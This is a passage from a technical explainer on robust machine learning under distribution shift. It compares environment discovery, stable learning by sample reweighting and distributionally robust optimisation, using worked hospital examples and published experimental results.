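The last split has the highest score of the four, which shows that a high score does not guarantee a useful split. It only sorts patients by their noise. The coefficient on X₁ becomes 1.64 in one group and 0.36 in the other, while the coefficient on X₂ is 0.76 in both. IRM would therefore drop X₁, the only stable input, and return (0, 0.76). This model's excess loss is 1.06 at A, 1.31 at B and 4.10 at C, which is worse than the pooled model's at all three.

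Liu and colleagues prove that uniform data have zero predictive heterogeneity in a simple linear setting, but they allow only splits that leave the noise unrelated to the inputs. Without that restriction, their bound is π times the noise variance. In their simulations, the estimate for uniform data shrank towards zero as the sample grew, so their search algorithm doesn't necessarily find splits like the last one.

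Liu and colleagues applied the algorithm to 6,882 Brazilian patients with COVID-19, and the score was highest with three groups. A single mortality model for all the patients relied mainly on blood oxygen and existing diseases. In one of the groups, which covered a wide range of ages, fever, cough, vomiting and diarrhoea were among the strongest predictors. Liu and colleagues suggest that doctors who rely on the overall pattern may underestimate the risk to younger patients. The groups can be useful even if they aren't distinct types of patient. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) treats subgroups as one way to represent variation, not as proof that natural types exist.

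A high score can also be a reason not to use a single model. Liu and Cui argue that if the groups have different predictive mechanisms, users shouldn't assume invariance and should collect more features or use several models. For A and B, we could train separate models if we recorded the hospital. Groups that an algorithm formed using the outcomes are less helpful, because we can't tell which model to use for a new patient whose outcome we don't know.

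### What happens when the split is wrong?

A random split does little harm, since it leaves IRM with the pooled model. A split that makes stable features look unstable can be much worse than no split. In a simulation by Liu, Wu and colleagues, the error was 1.43 for EIIL and 0.74 for pooled training when the spurious relation was reversed. On their version of the coloured digits, grouping images by appearance alone and then applying IRM gave 25.9% accuracy, compared with 40.6% for pooled training and 72.7% for IRM with the groups their algorithm found. The number of groups mattered less. With four true groups, choosing too few increased the error, though it stayed below that of pooled training. Choosing too many made little difference.

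*Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift* (2026) checks whether the inputs reveal which constructed environment a case belongs to. It requires at least one input to carry 0.05 nats of information about the environment (a nat is about 1.44 bits), and its own environments all pass, with 0.396 nats or more. This check can detect when a split has no covariate shift, but it would reject the true split into A and B because they differ only in how the inputs relate to Y.

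A more direct check is to find out which attributes the model uses. *UNMASK* (2026) does this for text classifiers. It looks for attributes related to the label in the training data, then tests whether the model relies on them, since a model may ignore many of these correlations. Someone still has to decide which of these attributes will be unreliable in future.

Environment labels for even a small validation set would help in choosing a method's settings. According to *Take One Gram of Neural Features, Get Enhanced Group Robustness* (2022), earlier methods for discovering environments didn't use such labels in training but still needed them to choose settings. The paper's method, GramClust, avoids this by grouping images with similar visual statistics and using those groups for validation as well as training. But if the groups don't reflect the change that matters, the validation score won't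 reflect it either.

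## How does stable learning use sample weights?

Stable learning also works without environment labels. It gives each case in a single training set a weight, rather than trying to recover the environments. The weights make some cases count more than others in the fit, with the aim of removing correlations among the inputs that may not hold in other environments.

*Stable Prediction with Model Misspecification and Agnostic Distribution Shift* (Kuang, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) assumes that every input is either stable or unstable. The stable inputs S determine the expected outcome through a function f that is the same in every environment. The unstable inputs V have no effect on the outcome, so E[Y | S, V] = f(S) in every environment. However, V may be correlated with S, and that correlation can change between environments. The data include all the stable inputs, but nobody knows which ones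 they are.

This is a form of covariate shift, which is usually handled by giving more weight to training cases that resemble those at the target. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) improves on this by computing the weights from a learned, lower-dimensional summary of the inputs. But any such method requires some information about the target, which is unknown in stable learning.

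With enough data, a model flexible enough to represent f would learn it and ignore V. The problem arises when the model has the wrong form, for example when it is linear and f is curved.

### Why a model of the wrong form uses unstable inputs

Suppose a hospital has equal numbers of young, middle-aged and old patients, coded 0, 1 and 2. On average, the young and middle-aged patients stay equally long, and the old patients stay three days longer. The hospital gives private rooms to 80% of its old patients and 20% of the rest. The rooms don't affect length of stay.

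A straight line in age can't fit this pattern. The best line predicts −0.5, 1 and 2.5 extra days for the three groups, but the true figures are 0, 0 and 3. A private room is a sign that the patient is old, so a linear model can use it to correct part of the error. Ordinary least squares gives age a coefficient of 1.33 and the private room 0.56.

| Model | Coefficient on age | Coefficient on private room | Excess loss at this hospital | Excess loss if room policy is reversed |
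|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 1.33 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Least squares on age alone | 1.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Using the private room as a predictor improves predictions slightly where the room policy stays the same, but makes them much worse at a hospital that gives private rooms to 20% of its old patients and 80% of the rest. More data from the first hospital would not change the coefficients, because they are already the best ones for a linear model there.

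Correlation among the inputs can also magnify the effect of small errors in a model's form. In *Stable Learning via Sample Reweighting*, Shen, Cui and colleagues (2019) consider an outcome that is linear in the inputs except for a term that never exceeds δ. They show that this term can shift the estimated slopes by up to δ/γ, even with unlimited data, where γ² is the smallest variance of the inputs in any direction. For two inputs with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, γ is about 0.32, so the shift can be as large as about three times δ. At a correlation of 0.99, it can reach ten times δ.

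### Making the inputs independent

The remedy is to weight the cases so that the inputs become independent of one another. If we want to keep the distribution of each single input, the weight for a case with inputs x₁, …, x_d is

w(x) = P(x₁) · P(x₂) · … · P(x_d) / P(x₁, x₂, …, x_d)

The numerator is how common the combination would be if the inputs were independent, and the denominator is how common it actually is. Rare combinations therefore get large weights. In the example, 40% of all patients have private rooms, which gives these weights:

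| Patients | With a private room | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Young or middle-aged | 2 | 0.75 |
| Old | 0.5 | 3 |

In the weighted data, 40% of every age group has a private room, so having a private room is independent of age. Least squares then gives the private-room input a coefficient of zero and returns the second model in the earlier table. We didn't need to know which of the two inputs was unstable.

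With many inputs, we can't estimate these probabilities by counting combinations, and researchers have proposed several other ways to find the weights.

### Decorrelated weighting regression

Kuang and colleagues only try to remove linear correlations. Their method, decorrelated weighting regression or DWR, looks for weights that make this sum small:

sum over all pairs of inputs of (weighted covariance of the pair)²

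The algorithm also limits the average squared weight, so that a few cases don't dominate, and keeps the average weight close to 1. It alternates between adjusting the weights and adjusting the coefficients of a weighted regression.

In one simulation, Kuang and colleagues used five stable and five unstable inputs. The outcome was a linear function of the stable inputs plus a product of three of them, and the fitted model omitted this product. They selected cases so that one unstable input was strongly correlated with the outcome in training, but the correlation varied or reversed in the test environments. The results below are for 2,000 training cases.

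| | Least squares | DWR |
|---|---|---|
| Total size of the unstable coefficients (ideally 0) | 0.332 | 0.077 |
| Average error over test environments | 0.514 | 0.473 |
| Standard deviation of error between environments | 0.090 | 0.012 |

DWR did worse than least squares in environments that resembled the training data, where the unstable input was still useful, but much better where the relation was reversed. Lasso and ridge regression, which shrink coefficients, did slightly worse than least squares. DWR also works less well with many inputs. When the training bias was weaker, it cut the total size of the unstable coefficients from 0.243 to 0.052 with ten inputs, but only from 0.661 to 0.606 with forty.

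Removing linear correlations isn't always enough. Suppose the hospital gives private rooms to half of its young and old patients but only 20% of the middle-aged. The room is now uncorrelated with age, so a method that only removes linear correlations can leave the weights equal. But patients in private rooms are still less likely to be middle-aged, and the straight line's error depends on whether a patient is middle-aged, so least squares gives the room a coefficient of 0.42. Kuang and colleagues suggest adding powers of the inputs to the covariances when this is a concern.

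### Shuffling the columns

Shen and colleagues aim for full independence. Their sample reweighted decorrelation operator, SRDO, gets the weights from a classifier:

1. Build an artificial data set by drawing each input's values separately at random from its column, which destroys any relation between columns.
2. Train a classifier to tell artificial rows from real ones.
3. Give each real row a weight equal to the classifier's probability that it is artificial divided by the probability that it is real.
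4. Divide the weights by their average, and use them in an ordinary regression.

In the original private-room example, old patients without private rooms make up 6.7% of the real rows and 20% of the artificial ones. An ideal classifier trained on equal numbers of real and artificial rows gives such a row a 75% chance of being artificial. The row's weight is therefore 0.75/0.25 = 3, as in the table.

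Shen and colleagues tested SRDO on simulated data with ten inputs in five pairs. The correlation within each pair was 0.9 in training and took other values in the tests. With 1,000 training cases, the average error was 1.476 for least squares and 1.225 for SRDO, and the standard deviation of the error across environments fell from 0.213 to 0.065. The simulation favors SRDO because it adds a disturbance in the direction in which the inputs vary least, where correlated inputs do the most harm. With 500 cases, SRDO had no advantage in average error (1.385 against 1.382), and its coefficients were further from the true ones than those of least squares.

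### Deep features

*Deep Stable Learning for Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2021) proposed StableNet, a method for images. A photograph has no columns to decorrelate, so StableNet uses the features that a neural network computes. If most of the dogs in the training photographs are in water, the network's features for dogs and for water are correlated. StableNet has no way to identify which features describe the dog, so it searches for sample weights that make all the features independent of each other.

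Features in a network can depend on each other nonlinearly, so StableNet passes each feature through several random cosine functions, known as random Fourier features. It then chooses sample weights that make the covariances between the transformed features as small as possible. Two features can be uncorrelated while their cosines are correlated, so this detects dependence that DWR would not. Training alternates between updating the network and updating the sample weights. Because each step uses only a small batch of images, StableNet keeps running averages of features and weights from earlier batches, so that the sample weights reflect more than the current batch. The sample weights aren't needed after training.

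Zhang and colleagues tested StableNet on PACS, a collection of photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of objects. They trained on three styles, one five times as common as each of the others, and tested on the fourth. Average accuracy over the four choices of test style was 72.9% for a standard network, 76.1% for the best competing method and 79.7% for StableNet. When the styles were more evenly balanced, StableNet reached 84.7%, slightly below the best competing method's 85.2%. On NICO, which contains photographs of objects in different contexts, StableNet raised accuracy from 51.7% to 59.8%.

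Later researchers have reused this kind of weighting for other purposes. *Factor Decorrelation Enhanced Data Removal from Deep Predictive Models* (2025) applies it when removing the influence of particular training data from a model.

### When do unstable inputs get zero weight?

*A Theoretical Analysis on Independence-driven Importance Weighting for Covariate-shift Generalization* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) explains why reweighting works for regression. They define the minimal stable variable set as the smallest set of inputs that predicts the expected outcome as well as all the inputs together. With unlimited data and weights that make the inputs exactly independent with mean zero, weighted least squares gives every input outside this set a coefficient of zero. This holds even when the true relation is not linear.

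The weights depend only on the inputs, so they don't change the relation of Y to X. For an unstable input V, the weighted average of VY therefore equals the weighted average of V f(S). Weighting makes V and S independent, so this average is the weighted mean of V, which is zero, times the weighted mean of f(S). The weighted inputs are also uncorrelated with each other, so V's coefficient depends only on the weighted average of VY and is also zero.

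Xu and colleagues prove a weaker form of the converse. For each input in the minimal stable set, some suitable weights give it a non-zero coefficient, but others may not. For example, suppose risk rises equally on both sides of a healthy middle heart rate. If the weighted heart rates are symmetric around that value, the best straight line is flat, and the method would drop heart rate even though it is a stable input.

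The theorem also requires every combination of input values to be possible in training. If the hospital gave private rooms to all its old patients and nobody else, no weights could separate age from room. The new environment must have the same possible inputs as the old one and differ only by covariate shift. The theory covers regression and two-class problems but may not extend to problems with more classes, such as PACS. It also doesn't cover networks whose features change during training.

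Even when the unstable inputs have a coefficient of zero, the rest of the model can be wrong. In the private-room example, the age-only model has an excess loss of 0.50 at the original hospital and 1 at a hospital where every patient is middle-aged. Xu and colleagues avoid this problem by using the weighted regression only to select inputs. In their simulations, they then trained a neural network, which could fit the curve, on the selected inputs.

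With finite data, their bound on the error in the coefficients has two main parts. The first is proportional to the largest possible weight and shrinks as the sample grows. The second comes from errors in the estimated weights and vanishes only if those weights approach the exact ones.

### What the weights cost

Unequal weights waste data, because the result depends mostly on the few cases with large weights. *Inverse Probability Weighting in a Post-Bayesian World* (2026) describes a standard measure of this loss, the effective sample size:

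(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

If all the weights are equal, this is simply the number of cases.

Take two inputs that are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and that agree in 80% of cases. Each of the two agreeing combinations makes up 40% of the data and each disagreeing one 10%, while independence requires 25% for all four. The weights are 0.25/0.4 = 0.625 for cases that agree and 0.25/0.1 = 2.5 for those that disagree. The average weight is 1 and the average squared weight is

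0.8 × 0.625² + 0.2 × 2.5² = 1.5625

so the effective sample is 1/1.5625, or 64% of the original. If the inputs agree in 95% of cases, the weights are 0.53 and 10, and only 19% is left. A thousand patients then provide about as much information as 190.

The losses multiply across separate pairs of inputs. If the inputs in each pair agree 80% of the time, one pair leaves an effective sample of 64% of the original, and five pairs leave 0.64⁵, or about 11%. Two normally distributed inputs with a correlation of 0.4 leave 71%, but at a correlation of 0.5 or more the average squared weight is infinite, and the share left falls towards zero as the sample grows. People can cap the weights to limit the loss, but this leaves some dependence between the inputs.

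Much of this loss is unnecessary, because correlations among the stable inputs do no harm. Yu, Cui and colleagues (2022), in *Stable Learning via Sparse Variable Independence*, ran a simulation like that of Kuang and colleagues, but with correlations of 0.9 among the stable inputs. DWR's effective sample size fell to as little as a tenth of the actual size. With 1,000 cases, its average error was 0.586, compared with 0.435 for least squares. Its error varied less between environments, but its highest error in any environment was still above that of least squares (0.676 against 0.572).

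### Decorrelating less

Yu and colleagues proposed sparse variable independence, or SVI, which makes two changes. The first is a penalty on the number of inputs the model uses. They prove that if the stable and unstable inputs are only weakly correlated, a penalised regression can select exactly the stable inputs, with probability approaching 1 as the sample grows. The weights therefore only need to reduce the correlations enough for the penalty to select the stable inputs. The proof assumes that the nonlinear part of the relation, which the linear model omits, is uncorrelated with the linear part.

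The second change is to stop decorrelating inputs that both look stable. The penalised regression gives each input i a probability μᵢ of being stable, and the next round multiplies each pair's covariance by

1 − μᵢμⱼ

before squaring it. If two inputs both have a probability of 0.9, the factor is 0.19, so the method largely leaves their correlation alone. If one has 0.9 and the other 0.1, the factor is 0.91. After several rounds, SVI selects the inputs with high probabilities and fits an unweighted model to them.

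In the simulation where DWR had an average error of 0.586, SVI had an error of 0.356, or 0.374 with a single round. Yu and colleagues have no proof that the rounds converge, although they did converge in the experiments. They note that the comparison only makes sense when the fitted model has the wrong form, since otherwise ordinary regression would find the stable inputs without sample weights.

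### Averaging the weights

In *Sample Weight Averaging for Stable Prediction*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) reduce this problem in a simpler way. They run the same weighting method ten times from different random starting points and average the ten sets of weights. This is possible because many sets of weights work equally well. Setting the weighted means and covariances of ten inputs to zero takes 55 equations, while 1,000 cases provide 1,000 weights to adjust. Yu and colleagues prove that the average of any such solutions is also a solution. Averaging reduces the error from random variation between runs, but not any error they share.

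The table gives average errors from simulations in which the stable inputs were strongly correlated. Least squares had an average error of 0.393 with 1,000 cases and 0.382 with 15,000.

| Method | 1,000 cases | 1,000 cases, averaged weights | 15,000 cases | 15,000 cases, averaged weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DWR | 0.600 | 0.507 | 0.391 | 0.375 |
| SRDO | 0.405 | 0.392 | 0.428 | 0.418 |
| SVI | 0.376 | 0.359 | 0.409 | 0.340 |

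Averaging always helped, but even then, with only ten inputs, DWR needed 15,000 cases to do better than least squares. SVI did best here, partly because the unstable inputs were only weakly correlated with each other. Yu and colleagues also ran a test with 1,000 cases, a stronger training bias and correlations of 0.7 for both groups of inputs. The error was 0.706 for SVI, 0.602 for least squares and 0.488 for SRDO. Averaging reduced SVI's error only to 0.653.

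Averaging also cannot recover the effective sample size lost by making the inputs independent. For the two inputs that agree 95% of the time, any weights that make them independent and keep each evenly split reduce the effective sample size to at most 19% of the original.

Fröhlich, Durst and Behr (2025), in *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting*, decorrelate one input from the others at each training step, rather than all inputs at once. They also even out the largest weights until the effective sample size reaches a minimum that the user chooses. A higher minimum gives better predictions on familiar data but removes less of the correlation. Their main aim is to measure which inputs matter, but in simulations the method often improved predictions in new environments too.

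### The two hospitals

At hospitals A and B, the inputs X₁ and X₂ are already uncorrelated, so DWR has no correlation to remove. If they are also independent, SRDO has no dependence to remove either. All the weights stay equal, and both methods return the pooled model, (1, 0.76), which has an excess loss of 3.10 at hospital C.

Reweighting would be no more useful here if the inputs were correlated. Suppose X₁ and X₂ were normally distributed with a correlation of 0.4 at both hospitals. In the merged data, the expected outcome would still be X₁ + 0.76X₂ for every combination of inputs, and weights that depend only on the inputs can't change this relationship. Reweighting to full independence would cut the effective sample size to 71% of the actual size and produce the same model.

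By Xu and colleagues' definition, X₂ is a stable input in the merged data because predictions are worse without it. But its effect differs between the hospitals, which violates stable learning's assumption of no concept shift.

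## What does distributionally robust optimisation protect against, and at what cost?

Stable learning computes its sample weights from the inputs alone, so it can't respond when the same inputs call for different predictions at different hospitals. Distributionally robust optimisation, or DRO, responds to the model's own errors. The user specifies an ambiguity set U of distributions, and training looks for the model f that minimises

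maximum of L(f, Q) over all distributions Q in U

The model's expected loss in a new environment can't exceed this maximum if the environment's distribution belongs to U, but there is no guarantee for distributions outside U. The choice of U is therefore the method's entire assumption about what may change. If U contains only the training distribution, the method is the same as pooled training, while a very large U makes the model guard against shifts that will never happen.

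*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces the approach to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of how much stock to order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. Very different distributions can share a mean and variance, so a set of distributions defined only by these two values always includes some implausible ones. Researchers later turned to sets centred on the training data, with an adjustable radius.

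### Divergence balls

A divergence compares how common each case is under two distributions. Let r be the density ratio, meaning how many times as common a case is in the new distribution as in the training distribution. Its average over the training data is 1. A chi-squared ball contains every distribution for which the average of (r − 1)² is at most some limit ρ. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, study this ball and a family of related ones. (They halve the average, so a limit of 0.25 here is 0.125 in their notation.)

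The expected loss under the new distribution is the training average of r times the loss. We can write it as the mean loss plus the average of (r − 1) × (loss − mean loss). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the second part is at most √ρ times the standard deviation of the loss. It reaches this limit when r − 1 is proportional to the loss minus its mean, so

worst-case loss = mean loss + √ρ × (standard deviation of the loss)

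*Variance-based regularization with convex objectives* (2016) shows that the formula is exact as long as it doesn't require a negative weight for any case. Minimising the right-hand side directly is hard in general, because the standard deviation isn't a convex function of the model's parameters. But the worst-case loss over the ball is convex whenever the ordinary loss is, so standard algorithms can find its minimum.

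We can apply this to the pooled hospital model, (1, 0.76), letting only the mix of hospitals change. Its excess loss is 0.058 for the 70% of patients at A and 0.314 for the 30% at B. The mean is 0.134 and the standard deviation is 0.117. With ρ = 0.25, the worst-case excess loss is

0.134 + 0.5 × 0.117 = 0.193

The density ratio in this worst case is 0.67 for A and 1.76 for B, so B's share of patients rises from 30% to 53%. Both ratios are positive and the formula is exact.

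Retraining for this ball gives the model (1, 0.6), which has an excess loss of 0.16 at both hospitals, so no change in the mix can increase this loss.

That calculation needs hospital labels. Without them, the ball contains every reweighting of individual patients. Suppose the inputs and noise are normally distributed, and the noise has variance 1. The pooled model's loss, now including noise, has a mean of 1.134 and a standard deviation of 1.617, so the worst-case loss is 1.943. In this worst case, only 32% of the patients come from B. Most of the extra weight goes to patients at either hospital whose outcomes happened to be unusual. Retraining changes the second coefficient only from 0.76 to 0.74, so a ball of the same nominal size protects B much less.

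Another set in the family allows each case to become at most 1/α times as common as in the training data. It contains every subpopulation that makes up at least a share α of that data. The worst-case loss over this set, known as conditional value at risk, is the average loss over the share α of cases that the model predicts worst.

With a small enough α, this set can protect hidden groups. Duchi and Namkoong consider linear regression on merged data from groups with different coefficients, where the inputs and noise are normal within each group. As α approaches zero, the solution approaches the model with the lowest worst-group loss, although the method never receives group labels. For A and B with equal noise, that model is (1, 0.6). The same merged records could have come from two hospitals with identical mixes of two types of patient, as in the earlier example with the unrecorded gene.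 In that case, the method would add 0.026 to the average loss at both hospitals without protecting either.

Concentrating on rare cases also takes more data. Under Duchi and Namkoong's guarantees, halving the error takes roughly four times as much data for the chi-squared ball, and roughly eight times as much for one of the larger balls they tested. They also prove that no method can do substantially better in the worst case.

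A divergence ball can cover changes in P(X) and in P(Y | X) that reweighting the training cases can produce. Reweighting can't add a value that never occurs in training. If no Boston record had an oxygen reading of exactly 21%, no reweighting of Boston's records would produce the Dresden records that do. With normal inputs and noise of variance 1, hospital C also lies outside a chi-squared ball of any radius, because the average squared density ratio between C and the pooled data is infinite.

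### Wasserstein balls

The Wasserstein distance measures how far we must move the data, on average, to turn one distribution into another. A ball defined by this distance can include distributions that give probability to values absent from the training data. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, give this as a reason to prefer the Wasserstein distance to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another common choice. If the true distribution is continuous, a Kullback–Leibler ball around a finite sample never contains it, because every distribution in the ball gives positive probability to the exact sample points.

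Finding the worst distribution in a Wasserstein ball looks like an infinite problem, since each case could move anywhere. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn prove that it reduces to a finite convex problem when the loss is the maximum of finitely many concave functions. For some losses it is a linear programme. There is also a simple upper bound, which Kuhn and colleagues derive for the ordinary average distance:

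worst-case loss ≤ mean loss + radius × (steepest slope of the loss)

The bound is exact if the loss is convex and the data can take any value. Training for the worst case in a Wasserstein ball is therefore closely related to regularisation that penalises models whose predictions change quickly.

Squared error has no steepest slope. With an average-distance ball, we could move a tiny share of patients a very long way and make the expected loss as large as we liked. We can avoid this by limiting the root-mean-square distance instead. Suppose the inputs can move by up to δ on this measure while the outcomes stay fixed. Moving a patient's inputs changes the error of a model (s, t) by at most the distance moved times √(s² + t²), so

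worst-case root-mean-square error = ordinary root-mean-square error + δ√(s² + t²)

The worst case occurs when every patient moves in the direction that increases the error, by an amount proportional to that error.

With δ = 0.2, a fifth of each input's standard deviation, and noise variance again equal to 1, the best model for the merged hospital data is (0.83, 0.63). The method shrinks both coefficients by 17%, although X₁ has the same effect at every hospital and X₂ doesn't. This is sensible protection against a recalibrated instrument or careless measurement, but the method uses no information that could distinguish X₂ from X₁.

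A larger ball doesn't solve this problem. Once δ reaches about 0.76, the best model is (0, 0), which predicts the average outcome for everybody. The distance from the pooled data to C is at least 0.97. The model (0.5, 1) has a root-mean-square error of 1.20 on the pooled data and 2.29 at C, and dividing the difference by √(0.5² + 1²) gives this bound. So any ball of this type that is large enough to include C leads to a model that ignores both inputs.

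Neural networks need a different approach, because finding the worst distribution is usually intractable for them. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, replace the fixed radius with a price γ on movement. At each training step, the method takes a case and searches for the changed version that maximises

loss − γ × (cost of the change)

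It then updates the model on the changed case. If the loss is smooth and γ is large enough, the function being searched has a single peak, so the search is easy. For the pooled hospital model, with squared distance as the cost, γ must exceed 1² + 0.76² = 1.58, or the search diverges. A large γ corresponds to a small radius, so the guarantees cover only small to moderate robustness. Training took five to ten times as long as ordinary training.

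The user can also shape the set by choosing the cost. Sinha and colleagues suggest an infinite cost for changing labels, or for changing anything outside a small region of an image. The cost could also depend on the geometry of the data, so that moving a case to an implausible combination of inputs has a higher cost than moving it the same distance among familiar combinations. In the hospital example, a high cost for changing X₁ and a low cost for changing X₂ would shrink mainly the unstable coefficient, but the user would have to know which input is unstable to choose those costs.

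### Labelled groups

Group DRO uses environment or group labels to define a much smaller set, which contains only mixtures of the training groups. The worst mixture is always a single group, so training minimises the largest group loss.

When hospitals A and B have equal noise, the distributionally robust solution is (1, 0.6). DRIG and V-REx also produce this model when their penalties are large. Its excess loss is 0.16 at both hospitals, and raising or lowering the second coefficient would increase the loss at one of them. At C, its excess loss is 1.6² = 2.56.

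Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, gave an algorithm that scales to large networks. It keeps a weight for each group and repeats two steps:

1. Increase the weight of a group according to its current loss, then rescale all the weights to sum to 1.
2. Update the model on a case from that group, with a step proportional to the group's weight.

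This takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training. The weights change gradually, which Sagawa and colleagues found more stable than switching to the worst group at every step.

When the loss is convex, the group DRO solution is also the ordinary solution for some reweighting of the data, so the robust model is the best possible model for at least one distribution in the set. Statisticians call this reweighted distribution the least favourable one. For A and B, it gives each a weight of 50%, since the average of 1 and 0.2 is 0.6.

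However, finding the weights usually means solving the DRO problem first, and simple guesses can fail. Sagawa and colleagues tested equal weights for all groups on MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Accuracy on the worst group was 66.4% with pooled training, 64.8% with equal weights and 77.7% with group DRO. For neural networks, whose loss isn't convex, there may be no group weights that give the robust solution.

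Group DRO is also sensitive to differences in noise. If the noise variance at A exceeds that at B by 0.64 or more, then even with A's own model, (1, 1), A's total loss is at least as large as B's. No other model can reduce A's loss, because all that remains is noise, so the method returns (1, 1), which has an excess loss of 0.64 at B.

Measuring each group's loss differently changes the answer. In one simulation, Duchi and Namkoong compare their method with an estimator that maximises the variance explained in the worst group. For A and B, that estimator gives (1, 0.2), which is B's own model. Its excess loss is 0.64 at A and 1.44 at C, so it protects C's patients better than group DRO does but predicts much less well for A's.

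### Why group DRO needs regularisation

Large neural networks can fit every training case almost perfectly. The loss is then close to zero in every group, so a network that minimises the average loss also minimises the worst group's loss. Group DRO then has almost no training loss left to reduce, even if the network does badly on new cases from the small groups.

Sagawa and colleagues showed this on three datasets. Waterbirds is the set of bird images described earlier. In CelebA, the task was to predict whether a celebrity in a photograph had blond hair, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images showed blond men. In MultiNLI, words such as "never" are spuriously correlated with the "contradiction" label. The table gives accuracy on the worst group in the test data.

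| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, standard settings | 60.0% | 41.1% | 65.7% |
| Group DRO, standard settings | 76.9% | 41.1% | 66.4% |
| Pooled, stopped early | 6.7% | 25.0% | 66.0% |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 86.0% | 88.3% | 77.7% |

With standard settings, group DRO helped only on Waterbirds. Stopping training early kept the networks from fitting every training example, and pooled training then lost accuracy mostly on the rare groups. Group DRO protected those groups, but its average accuracy was 0.6 to 2.8 percentage points lower than that of pooled training stopped early. A strong penalty on the size of the network's weights had a similar effect on the two image datasets but didn't help on MultiNLI.

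The model can still overfit small groups. On Waterbirds, with the strong penalty, accuracy in the smallest group was 15.4 points lower on test data than on training data, compared with 1.0 point in the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n to each group's training loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant the user chooses. This raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

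These gains require someone to identify the spurious attribute and label it in the training data. They are strong evidence that group DRO protects the groups defined by those labels, but weak evidence that it offers any other protection.

### When robust training returns the ordinary classifier

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, found a serious problem with divergence balls in classification. People usually judge a classifier by its error rate, which counts every mistake as 1 and every correct answer as 0. The worst distribution in the ball moves weight from correct answers to mistakes, and how much it can move depends only on how many mistakes there are, not on whom they affect.

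Suppose one classifier is wrong for 10% of patients at both hospitals. Another is right for everyone at A and wrong for a third of the patients at B, so its overall error rate is also 10%. For both classifiers, the standard deviation of the error is √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.3, so with ρ = 0.25 the worst-case error rate over the divergence ball is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 25%. They are therefore tied under this criterion. Under group DRO the first is better, because its worst group has an error rate of 10% instead of 33%.

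Hu and colleagues prove that ranking classifiers by worst-case error rate gives the same order as ranking them by ordinary error rate, as long as the worst-case rate is below 100%. Choosing a classifier's settings by worst-case error rate therefore selects the classifier that makes the fewest mistakes on the training distribution.

Classifiers are usually trained on a smoother loss, but the problem remains. With unlimited data and a fully flexible model, DRO with the standard losses still gives the most accurate classifier for the training distribution. With finite data and a limited model, Hu and colleagues show that any solution DRO reaches could also come from ordinary training with a steeper loss, which penalises large errors more heavily. The steeper loss can change the classifier, but mainly by making it more sensitive to outliers.

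Regression is different, because people often judge the model by the same loss they used in training. Classifiers can also benefit when judged by that loss. In a simulation by Duchi and Namkoong, the true boundary between two classes rotated after training. Pooled training did best without rotation, and the most robust method did best when the rotation was large. But they measured the smooth training loss, not the error rate, so their result is compatible with that of Hu and colleagues.

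As a remedy, Hu and colleagues propose building assumptions about the structure of the shift into the ambiguity set. Group DRO does this by requiring all the cases in a group to gain or lose weight together.

### Outliers and wrong labels

A method that gives more weight to badly predicted cases also gives more weight to mistakes in the data. For example, a clerk might record one patient's outcome wrongly by ten times the standard deviation of the noise. In a very large dataset, the worst distribution in a chi-squared ball on individual patients, with ρ = 0.25, gives this record about 30 times the average weight. Hu and colleagues advise particular care to keep outliers out of the data when using divergence balls for regression.

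Robust statistics takes the opposite approach because it aims to limit the influence of bad records. Kuhn and colleagues note that many of its estimators come from optimising for the best distribution in an ambiguity set instead of the worst. The best distribution gives less weight to cases that fit poorly. A badly predicted patient could be a data-entry error or a member of a neglected group, and we can't tell which from the loss alone. Group labels help because one wrong record has little effect on the average loss of a large group.

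### How large should the set be?

If future cases come from the same distribution as the training data, the ball only has to allow for sampling error. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn calculate how large a Wasserstein ball's radius must be for the ball to contain the true distribution with a chosen probability. The radius shrinks as the sample grows, but slowly when there are many variables. With ten variables, halving the radius takes about a thousand times as much data. They say the formula is too cautious in practice and recommend choosing the radius by cross-validation.

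To protect against a new environment, the radius must not shrink to zero as the sample grows, because adding patients from A and B doesn't make C any more similar to them. Duchi and Namkoong call the choice of divergence and radius an important open question and offer two rules of thumb. One is to sort the training cases by outcome, divide them into five equal groups and choose the radius that does best on held-out cases from the worst group. The other is to use a small validation set from a population known to be harder than average. Both worked well in their simulations, but they assume that differences within the available data resemble future ones.

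Sagawa and colleagues object that large divergence balls make models too pessimistic, because the models are trained against implausible distributions. The hospital example supports this objection. The chi-squared ball on patients mostly protected against unlucky noise, and the larger Wasserstein balls produced a model that predicted nothing. Group DRO avoids both problems by allowing far fewer kinds of change, though those changes can be much larger.

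The mathematics of distributionally robust optimisation is more developed than the guidance on choosing an ambiguity set. The survey by Kuhn and colleagues covers exact solutions, algorithms and statistical guarantees for many types of set. But for Wasserstein balls and general losses, no exact finite version of the problem is available, so users must rely on bounds. Computing the slope in the simple bound can itself be NP-hard.

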